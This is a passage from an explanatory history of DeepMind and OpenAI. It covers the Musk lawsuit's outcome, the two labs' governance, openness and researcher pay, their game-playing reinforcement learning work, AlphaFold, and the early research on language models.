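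The jurors found that the claims were filed too late, so they skipped the remaining questions, as the verdict form instructed. Their finding was advisory, because a judge decides claims about charitable trusts. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Therefore, no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. Musk called the result a technicality, and OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the verdict settled neither point.

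Musk announced an appeal at once, but he could not simply file one while other parts of the case were unfinished, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she had not issued one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Some reports mention an appeal by Musk's company xAI that is already before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it concerns a different lawsuit about trade secrets.

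The claims still pending are mainly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing competitors, and that its exclusive technology and computing arrangements with Microsoft shut others out. Mondaq reports that Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate all claims that have not reached a final judgment, according to MLex (2026). If the parties settle, a court might never rule on the founding mission.

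### Did Google and Microsoft capture the laboratories?

Olson argues in *Supremacy* that Hassabis and Altman both set out to keep AGI out of the hands of a large company, but that each ended up making one stronger. She is right about DeepMind. Google turned down the separate structure, replaced the outside ethics board with its own executives, and dropped its pledge on weapons. Hassabis still kept considerable freedom. He stayed in London, spent years on protein structures without a product planned, and took over Google Brain in 2023. But he had this freedom because Google's leaders trusted him, and they could have taken it back.

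Her argument is less convincing for OpenAI. Microsoft could not prevent Altman's dismissal and does not appoint the board. It owns about a quarter of the company, and OpenAI has since bought computing power from several of Microsoft's competitors. Two state governments also helped stop the nonprofit from giving up control, while nobody had comparable power over Google's treatment of DeepMind.

But the nonprofit also lost much of what it was supposed to protect, including the cap on investors' profits and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence. Much of the power it lost in practice went to Altman and the staff, and investors as a group gained the profits above the cap. OpenAI's structure kept any one funder from controlling the company, but it was much less successful at keeping a board without a financial interest in charge.

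The difference between the two laboratories came partly from timing. OpenAI's founders wrote their rules before they took Microsoft's money, so Microsoft had to bargain for changes, whereas DeepMind's founders sold the whole company to Google and then asked for some control back.

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the leader | Who can block a release | Who can refuse a use | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
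| DeepMind, 2014 terms | Google | Google, with an ethics board of unknown powers | Google, which promised no military use | Google |
| DeepMind since 2021 | Google | Google, through its own executives | Google | Google |
| OpenAI as a nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The board | The board | The board | The nonprofit |
| Musk's proposal, 2017 (rejected) | Musk, while his appointees have a majority | Musk, on the same condition | Musk, on the same condition | A company in which Musk has 50–60% |
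| OpenAI with capped profits, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board, though Altman's dismissal lasted only days | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, except for uses that Microsoft's licence allows | The company, with profits above the cap going to the nonprofit and AGI outside Microsoft's licence |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | Directors whom the Foundation appoints | The Foundation's safety committee | The company's directors, except for uses that Microsoft's licence allows | The company, in which Microsoft began with about 27% and the Foundation with about 26% |

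## Open publication and the contest for researchers

DeepMind and OpenAI both published most of their research in their early years, and both later withheld work that competitors could use. OpenAI's leaders planned from its first month to share less as AGI came closer. In the meantime, openness helped them hire researchers whom the large technology companies also wanted.

### Four kinds of openness

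People call a laboratory "open" for four reasons. It may publish papers that explain how its systems work, release the code that trains or runs them, or release a model's trained weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Or it may share only the benefits, for example by letting the public use a model for free.

A competitor that has only the paper describing a model still needs engineers, data and chips to train its own version, but a competitor that has the model's weights can skip the training. A company can switch off a service that people misuse, but it cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

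| System | Paper | Code | Weights | Use by the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016) | Detailed | No | No | None |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Detailed | In part | Yes, in full after nine months | Free download |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Detailed | No | No | Paid service |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2021) | Detailed | Yes | Yes | Free download and database |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | No technical details | No | No | Paid service |
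| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Detailed | After six months | After six months, for academics who applied | Free website with limits |

OpenAI now bases its claim to openness mostly on public benefit. In its March 2024 reply to Musk, it cited a free version of its AI that hundreds of millions of people used, and Iceland's use of GPT-4 to preserve the Icelandic language. DeepMind can make a similar claim for AlphaFold 2, which more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. But a free chatbot also attracts paying customers, so it is weaker evidence of generosity than giving away a model's weights.

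### Hassabis's email of January 2016

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on a rocket landing and to question his and Altman's praise of open-source AI in interviews. In the thread, which Internal Tech Emails published, he wrote that open-sourcing was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay that includes a fable about cheap atomic bombs, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

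Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He wrote that if this happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind.

Sutskever did not dispute this argument, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly medium term. Musk replied that he agreed.

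When OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, it blacked out Hassabis's name. It also replaced the remark about recruitment with an ellipsis in the main text of its post, although the copy of the email further down included it. Hassabis's name became public with the 2026 trial. He wrote that openness would not solve "the safety problem", which The Verge's trial report, as reposted by Digitpatrox, misquotes as "the AI problem".

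Hassabis was right that nobody can recall a dangerous method after publishing it. But the scenario requires a malicious actor with a huge amount of hardware, which few people had in 2016. Karpathy told Musk two years later that new algorithms were "inert" without scale. If so, publishing mainly helped large companies, including Google, which OpenAI wanted to counter. Hassabis also had a competitive reason to object, because the leading laboratory has the most to lose when everyone shares. He evidently did not object to all publication, since DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in *Nature* later that month.

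Sutskever's plan had no rule for deciding when AGI was close enough to stop sharing. In a hard takeoff there might be very little warning, and OpenAI's earlier papers would still be available to everyone. The plan also let OpenAI attract people with a policy that its leaders expected to abandon. They were partly open about this. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker saying that giving research away might not be best in the longer term. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce publication, so anyone who joined after that had fair warning.

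### The auction for Geoffrey Hinton's company

Neural network researchers were scarce because universities had trained few of them. Metz (2021) writes in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that most computer scientists had given up on neural networks by the 2000s. Hinton's university refused for years to hire a second professor to work with him on neural networks. In 2012, Hinton and two students, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier programs. Companies suddenly wanted people with this skill, but training new researchers to doctoral level takes years.

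The Chinese company Baidu offered $12 million for a few years of the three men's work. Hinton asked whether he could seek other offers, formed a company with no products, and auctioned it by email that December from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind took part, and Hinton told none of them who the others were. After each bid, the bidders had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million.

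DeepMind had raised only about $12 million, but it could offer $10 million because it bid in shares. It soon dropped out. Microsoft left at about $22 million, while Google and Baidu went on to $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person. Hinton then stopped the bidding for the night and decided to sell to Google without asking for more. Google's bidders thought he was joking, but he cared more about finding the right home for the research than about the highest price.

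Google had also offered Hinton computing power. Peter Norvig, one of its research directors, told MIT Technology Review that it had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. A company with more chips could therefore hire better researchers, who would make better use of the chips. By 2015 technology companies were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

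### Recruiting Sutskever, and what OpenAI paid

Hassabis had wanted to hire Sutskever for DeepMind, Huxiu reports, but Sutskever went to Google through the auction. In 2015 Musk and Altman tried to recruit him from Google. In a 2025 deposition quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, Musk called Sutskever OpenAI's most crucial recruit. He testified that Sutskever changed his mind several times while Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him. Musk said Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left. Elsewhere Musk has blamed the end of their friendship on their argument about digital life.

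On the morning of 11 December 2015, the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make massive counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He said DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at a conference, and he asked to raise everyone's pay at OpenAI by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Sutskever firmly committed to joining OpenAI only that day, a little over an hour before the announcement.

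Altman was passing on what he had heard, and the published emails do not include any of the counteroffers. But OpenAI acted on the warning. Brockman wrote to Musk on 21 February 2016 that the day after the launch, OpenAI had raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. He also listed what others were paying.

| Offer or salary in Brockman's email | Pay per year |
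|---|---|
| DeepMind's offer to John Schulman | $250,000 in all |
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000, plus Y Combinator stock |
| OpenAI, new hires | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 |
| Apple's offers | $550,000 in cash, presumably plus stock |
| Google, Ian Goodfellow | $765,000, mostly in stock |
| Facebook, Andrew Tulloch | $800,000, much of it in stock |
| Facebook's verbal offer to Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million |

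Musk feared DeepMind most, but its offer was the lowest on the list, and Schulman thought he could easily have raised it to only $300,000. Judging by these figures, Facebook and Google's California laboratory were bigger threats to OpenAI.

The nearly equal salaries did not last. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million for 2016, according to tax filings reported by The New York Times in 2018. Goodfellow received more than $800,000, although he didn't join until March. He returned to Google in 2017.

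Zaremba gave up most of a million dollars a year in pay to join OpenAI. He told *Wired* in 2016 that the "borderline crazy" offers had put him off. Openness may have been part of OpenAI's appeal, as Sutskever believed, but so were its purpose and the other people joining. Zaremba's choice alone can't show how much each of these mattered.

In January 2018, Brockman told Musk in an email, which OpenAI later published, that OpenAI lost people almost entirely over pay. He also wrote, "We don't encourage paper writing," although OpenAI had promised at its launch to encourage it. Brockman had a reason to play down papers, because Musk had just used Karpathy's count of conference submissions to argue that OpenAI was failing. But in the same email, he said he wanted OpenAI to set an example of openness so that other laboratories would stay open too.

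### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version, citing worries about malicious uses. Withholding the full model's weights delayed others by about six months, because OpenAI had published its method and two graduate students used the description to build their own copy by August, with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

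OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, its much larger model of 2020. It offered the model through a paid service. OpenAI said the income would fund research and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. It also argued that few organisations other than large companies could afford to run GPT-3 themselves. Microsoft got an exclusive licence to the underlying model that September. Other laboratories could still read how many parameters GPT-3 had, what text OpenAI had trained it on, and how much compute the training took.

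OpenAI left the model's size, architecture, training data and training method out of its GPT-4 report in March 2023, citing the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. He had recommended becoming less open seven years earlier, so the decision did not reflect a recent change of mind.

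### Google DeepMind's publication rules and non-competes

Google tightened its publication rules soon after ChatGPT came out. According to The Washington Post, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers in February 2023 they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also introduced stricter vetting of papers. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

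DeepMind now held "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine releasing the transformer papers now. A former researcher said the company had come to care more about products and less about the public good, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. These accounts all repeat one Financial Times investigation, so they are not independent evidence.

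When laboratories publish less, their researchers become more valuable to competitors. Suppose a researcher finds a way to cut 20% from the cost of a $100 million training run (both numbers are invented). If the laboratory publishes the method, every competitor can save $20 million without hiring anyone. If the laboratory keeps it secret, a competitor might pay the researcher up to $20 million extra to join and bring the method along, although confidentiality agreements limit what a new employee can legally reveal.

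According to Huxiu, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in autumn 2019 wanted to warn Hassabis to take language models seriously. He could not reveal that OpenAI was working on a much larger successor to GPT-2, so he sent Hassabis an article he had published while at OpenAI, which argued that language was enough.

Google DeepMind has also used contracts to slow such moves. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its British staff had non-compete terms that barred them from working for a competitor for six months or a year, with pay. Google said it used such terms selectively. Nando de Freitas, by then at Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape. California does not enforce these terms against ordinary employees, so Google could not have used one to stop Sutskever from joining OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot use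 them to stop its San Francisco staff from leaving for a competitor.

The sums offered to researchers have grown enormously since Brockman's email. In 2023 Mira Murati wrote to Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI must not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", according to PC Gamer. In 2025, as in 2015, some researchers would not move for money alone. Fortune reported that year that Anthropic's staff were turning down $100 million offers from Mark Zuckerberg, even though their chief executive was not matching the salaries.

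### The departures of 2026

John Jumper announced on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, a day after Noam Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Less than two years earlier, Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back from the start-up Character.AI. Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, had spent his last months at Google on AI coding tools, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. In July the Financial Times revealed that Google DeepMind had broken up the original AlphaFold team, Exame (2026) reports.

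David Silver, the lead researcher behind AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning rather than large language models. In August Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini with Shazeer, so Google lost all three of the model's technical leaders within about two months.

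Competition for staff only partly explains the turmoil. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) links it to exhaustion and delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed release dates in June and July. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Not all of Anthropic's well-known recruits came from Google. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined in May from his own start-up, according to Mint.

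### Rivalry, safety or commerce?

Safety concerns explain OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 better than they explain any later restriction on publication. OpenAI had no product to protect, published its method, and released the weights once it was less worried. Safety is a much weaker explanation for Google DeepMind's six-month embargo. A dangerous method will probably still be dangerous six months later, but by then the company may have used its head start to release a product.

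Commercial motives and rivalry are hard to separate. Even a company with no competitors would withhold a model's weights if it wanted to charge for access, but it would have little reason to hide the model's parameter count. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but disclosed its parameter count, which looks mainly commercial. Its refusal to disclose GPT-4's parameter count looks much more like rivalry. Google DeepMind's initial decision to withhold AlphaFold 3's code was also commercial. OpenAI had no comparable program, and a Google DeepMind executive told *Nature* that the company had to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

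Some of Google DeepMind's reported decisions don't fit any of these explanations neatly. Sherwood News reports that the lab held back research showing that Google's models performed worse than others, which is easy to understand in a competitive market. But the lab reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that research might have helped Google, so perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public fight.

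Rivalry has also made OpenAI more open at times. In 2022 text messages that appear in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, Sutskever worried that OpenAI's open-source plans did not go far enough to "really hurt" the start-up Stability AI. Murati wanted to win over developers who used open models. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with open weights, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI released open-weight models that August but kept its best models closed.

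The rivalry most clearly affected which methods the labs published, especially at Google, which changed its publication rules within three months of ChatGPT's release. Without OpenAI, Google would probably still have kept the weights of its best models private for commercial reasons, but it would have had much less reason to regret publishing the transformer.

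## Games and reinforcement learning

For most of the 2010s, DeepMind's main plan for reaching AGI was to build programs that learned games by trial and error, give them harder games, and then apply the same methods to the real world. OpenAI followed much the same plan in its first few years and tried to beat DeepMind at it. The programs became superhuman at one game after another, but none became general. By the end of 2020, the most important new results at both laboratories came from other methods.

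### Why DeepMind began with games

Games have built-in scores and can run faster than real time, and a program can lose a million times without breaking anything. Hassabis also had personal reasons for choosing games. In a summary of Mallaby's biography, Pan traces Hassabis's preference for tests with a clear result to his years of competitive chess. In his doctoral research, Hassabis had found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, also could not imagine new experiences. He concluded that an intelligent machine has to play out possible futures, not just recognise patterns.

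David Silver, who had founded a games studio with Hassabis, knew the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In 2004, when the method was out of fashion, he picked up a textbook on it and went to Canada to do a doctorate with Richard Sutton, who had co-written it. The method had produced a superhuman backgammon program in the 1990s, but attempts to repeat this with chess and Go did badly. Researchers also knew that combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could make a program's estimates unstable.

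### How the Atari program learned

In December 2013, a month before Google bought DeepMind, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image. It was not given the rules or told what the objects were.

The program shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the last four to a neural network, because a single picture cannot show which way a ball is moving. The network produced one number for each of the 4 to 18 joystick actions available in a game. This number, called *Q*, estimated the total future reward from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The program chose all its actions at random at first, then gradually reduced this to one in ten over the first million frames, otherwise taking the action with the highest *Q*. The random moves let it discover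 things it would otherwise never try.

In its simplest form, the rule for improving an estimate is

new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (*r* + *γ* × best next *Q* − old *Q*).

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, and "best next *Q*" is the highest estimate on the next screen. The discount *γ*, a little below 1, makes later points count for less, and *α* sets the size of each correction.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In an example with invented numbers, the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The program moves left, the ball knocks out a brick, and the reward is 1. The highest estimate for the next screen is 3.0. If *γ* is 0.9, moving left now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than the original estimate. If *α* is 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17, to 2.17.

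The correction then spreads to earlier moves. If moving left is the best action on this screen and the move that led there scored nothing, the estimated value of that earlier move rises from 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80 to 0.9 × 2.17 = 1.95. After many repetitions, the program can value a move for points that arrive much later.

This rule suits a table with one entry per situation, but Atari games have far too many possible screens for that. The program instead adjusted the network's weights to bring its estimate closer to the target, which also changed its estimates for similar screens.

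Mnih and colleagues kept a memory of the last million frames and trained the network on 32 randomly chosen moments at a time, a method they called "experience replay". Learning from each move as it happened would have worked badly, because consecutive screens are nearly identical. A program that favoured moving left would also see mostly the left side of the screen and learn little about the right.

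| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

The program beat the human expert on three games and fell far short on three others, a gap that Mnih and colleagues attributed to those games' need for longer-term strategy. The human had played each game for about two hours, while the program trained on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play.

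The researchers used the same design for every game, with one exception. The program normally processed every fourth frame to save time, but the lasers in Space Invaders were invisible at that interval because of how they blinked, so the researchers used every third frame for that game. They still trained a separate network for each game, so a network that had mastered Pong could not play Breakout.

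In February 2015 DeepMind published a stronger version of its Atari program in *Nature*. It played 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. Games with rare rewards remained very hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, random moves almost never earn a first point, so the program has nothing to learn from. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got around this by starting the program from positions that human players had reached. DeepMind did not pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set until 2020. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how the system that did so added a "meta-controller" to manage the learning.

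### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar

Go was a much harder problem, with around 250 legal moves in a typical position. One of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. A second network estimated who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a tree search, which explores possible lines of play.

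In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professionals. AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned without human games. It started with only the rules. During training, a tree search found better moves than the network's own, and the network learned to imitate them. The same method worked for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It won 28 games of their first 100-game match and drew the rest. Some chess programmers objected to Stockfish's settings in that match. In a later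 match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

After chess and Go, in which players can see the whole board, DeepMind chose StarCraft II, a war game in which players act in real time and much of the map is hidden. AlphaStar learned first from human games and then by playing in a league of programs that trained to exploit one another's weaknesses. In January 2019 DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each in private, but it lost a live game to one of them. By October it ranked above 99.8% of active players.

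### Gym, Universe and the robot hand

OpenAI's first contributions were tools. Gym, released in April 2016, was a free collection of games and simulated robots that became a standard. They all worked with the same few commands, so researchers could compare their methods fairly. The more ambitious Universe, released that December, let a program use more than 1,000 games and web pages as a person would, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that a program with such varied practice would pick up new tasks quickly. In June 2017 Sutskever said of the work on learning new games, "Fundamentally, we're not where we want to be", and OpenAI later abandoned Universe.

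In the same update, which OpenAI made public in 2024, Sutskever promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. In July 2018 OpenAI showed a hand turning a block to a requested position. It had learned entirely in simulation, where the researchers varied properties such as friction and the block's size so that the real hand would be one more variation.

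OpenAI's robot hand did not solve a Rubik's Cube until October 2019, more than two years after the company promised it would. The hand solved the hardest scrambles about 20% of the time. A neural network controlled the hand's movements, while an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021.

### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI seems to have chosen the game partly for scientific reasons and partly to build its reputation. In February 2016, Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". By November, OpenAI was collecting recordings of expert Dota games. In July 2017, Sutskever began a list of OpenAI's needs with "the best AI results each year", giving Dota as an example. The next day, Brockman and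 Musk agreed to announce the result around The International, the game's world championship.

Brockman testified in 2026 that Dota was his idea, and OpenAI (2019) said it wanted a problem existing methods could not solve. No published email gives reputation as the reason for choosing this game. But OpenAI was watching DeepMind. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), Brockman also said that DeepMind was working on a different game and "had nothing" yet, which contributed to OpenAI's decision not to open-source its technology.

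The team began with the one-on-one version of Dota. In May 2017, a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players said he was improving faster than the bot. On 11 August, the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage. Musk called this win the "triggering event" for turning OpenAI into a company.

OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had learned "from scratch by self-play", that is, by playing against copies of itself. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) qualified this by describing some "coaching". The researchers had chosen which sets of items the bot could buy and had trained one opening manoeuvre separately. After a professional beat the bot on Monday with an unusual purchase, they added that purchase to the list. On Wednesday, twenty minutes before the next professional arrived, they finished combining the newest bot with Monday's version,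 which would play the opening.

The day after the match, Irpan (2017) warned in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the bot could probably play only one character, against an opponent using the same character. Sutskever had told Musk in July that the bot was "no longer exploitable", but visitors at the championship played more than 1,000 games against it and found three reliable ways to win. In one, the player led a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell.

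### OpenAI Five

The full team version, OpenAI Five, lost both its games against professionals in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of 159 million parameters, with a copy controlling each of the five characters. The network made about 20,000 decisions per game, compared with 150 moves in Go, and chose from at least 8,000 possible actions each time. It played 80% of its practice games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The training method, proximal policy optimization, made actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limited how far each update could change the network. OpenAI had published the method in 2017, and Sutskever told Musk that July that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm for its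 own simulated athletes.

OpenAI Five trained for ten months and played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 6.7 × 10²² operations), roughly a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 a year later.

OpenAI had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but concluded that it mainly needed more scale. Brockman testified that the first Dota bot ran on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the bot kept getting "2x better". Twelve doublings would take 16 cores past the 60,000 that OpenAI listed for the one-on-one bot.

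Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data in each update made OpenAI Five's early training only about 2.5 times faster, and that using data only a few minutes out of date slowed learning badly. When they trained a new network from scratch with the finished software and settings, it needed only about 20% of the original compute and beat the old one in over 98% of games. Much of the compute used to train OpenAI Five therefore went into working out how to train it.

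The win over OG also came with restrictions. OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and it received data about the game instead of the picture on the screen. OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, which OpenAI counted as wins. Excluding them, the system won 99.0%.

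### Why games did not lead to general AI

Sutskever had expected much more from this approach. In June 2017 he called self-play "magical" because opponents who improve together always give each other a suitable challenge and so must become more intelligent "without bound". In July he wrote that within about four years a single overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought researchers would find that algorithm after another two to four years of work in competitive simulations.

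The weakness in the argument is that self-play makes the opponent stronger without making the environment more varied. A program can improve at Dota forever without encountering language or everyday physical settings. TechCentral reported in 2018 that most AI systems were still "idiot savants" that could solve only one problem. Even within Dota, OpenAI had trouble broadening what its bots could do. It tried to raise the number of characters to 25, but the bots did not learn the new ones fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG.

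The amount of practice was an even bigger obstacle outside games. A single robot learning at normal speed would have needed 45,000 years to get as much. After the OG match, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote, in a post that Packt Hub quotes, that games in which a program can play itself for that long "are quite different from acting out in the world". OpenAI acknowledged the problem and pointed to its robot hand as a partial answer. But that approach requires an accurate simulation, and nobody knew how to simulate an office or a conversation. Most useful work also has no score, which is why OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had begun to train programs on human preferences.

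Reinforcement learning remained in use as a way to train chatbots. The games also left OpenAI with engineers who could keep thousands of chips working on one experiment for months. Jakub Pachocki, who trained the first Dota bot, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. OpenAI now had evidence to show investors, too. According to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), Microsoft's Kevin Scott testified that OpenAI said it needed more data and computing power, which would make its systems far more powerful.

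### AlphaFold

DeepMind started work on proteins in 2016, soon after the match in Seoul had given it the confidence to try a famous scientific problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take years. Like a game, the problem of predicting a protein's shape had a clear score. Every two years, teams in an international contest called CASP predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

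The first AlphaFold won in 2018, but its predictions were not accurate enough for most biologists to rely on. Pan writes that at a critical moment in the project, Hassabis used a test he had devised after his games studio failed. Engineers at the studio had kept agreeing to things they could not do. When a team was stuck, he would listen to it and judge whether it was still producing ideas, even wrong ones.

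AlphaFold 2, a new design, won in November 2020 with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly a third of the next best team's.

AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from about 170,000 known protein structures rather than through reinforcement learning. For each new protein, it also compared related proteins from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. The network used such clues to estimate how the parts fit together, then predicted the atoms' positions.

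In October 2024 Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs proteins that do not exist in nature.

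## Language models and the bet on scale

Between 2017 and 2020, programs that predict text overtook game-playing programs as the most promising route to AGI, and OpenAI changed course before DeepMind did. The methods were public, since Google had published the transformer and researchers had been building text predictors for decades. But OpenAI's leaders came to believe that a text predictor would become more general as it grew, and they spent heavily on that belief while DeepMind's leaders still doubted it. In 2022 DeepMind found that both laboratories had been training models that were too big for the amount of text they used.

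### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "The dog ate its dinner because it was", a good model might give "hungry" 50% and "purple" almost nothing. Nobody has to label the training text, because the text itself shows which token comes next. The training program checks the probability the model gave to that token, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability.

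Researchers measure the model's error, called the loss, as

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct token).

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 4.61 if it gave it 1%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 13.5% would have an average loss of 2.0.

OpenAI had early evidence that learning to predict text could teach a network something more useful. In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), Alec Radford, Sutskever and three colleagues described a network that had spent a month learning to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training included no labels showing which reviews were favourable. Yet the researchers could use the network's 4,096 internal numbers to classify sentences as positive or negative, with 91.8% accuracy on a standard test,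 against a previous best of 90.2%. They needed 11 labelled examples, instead of 6,920, to match one older method.

One of those 4,096 numbers held almost all the information about sentiment. The researchers could make the network write a glowing review or a hostile one by setting that number by hand. The network probably learned to track sentiment because knowing whether a reviewer liked the product makes it easier to predict what they will write next.

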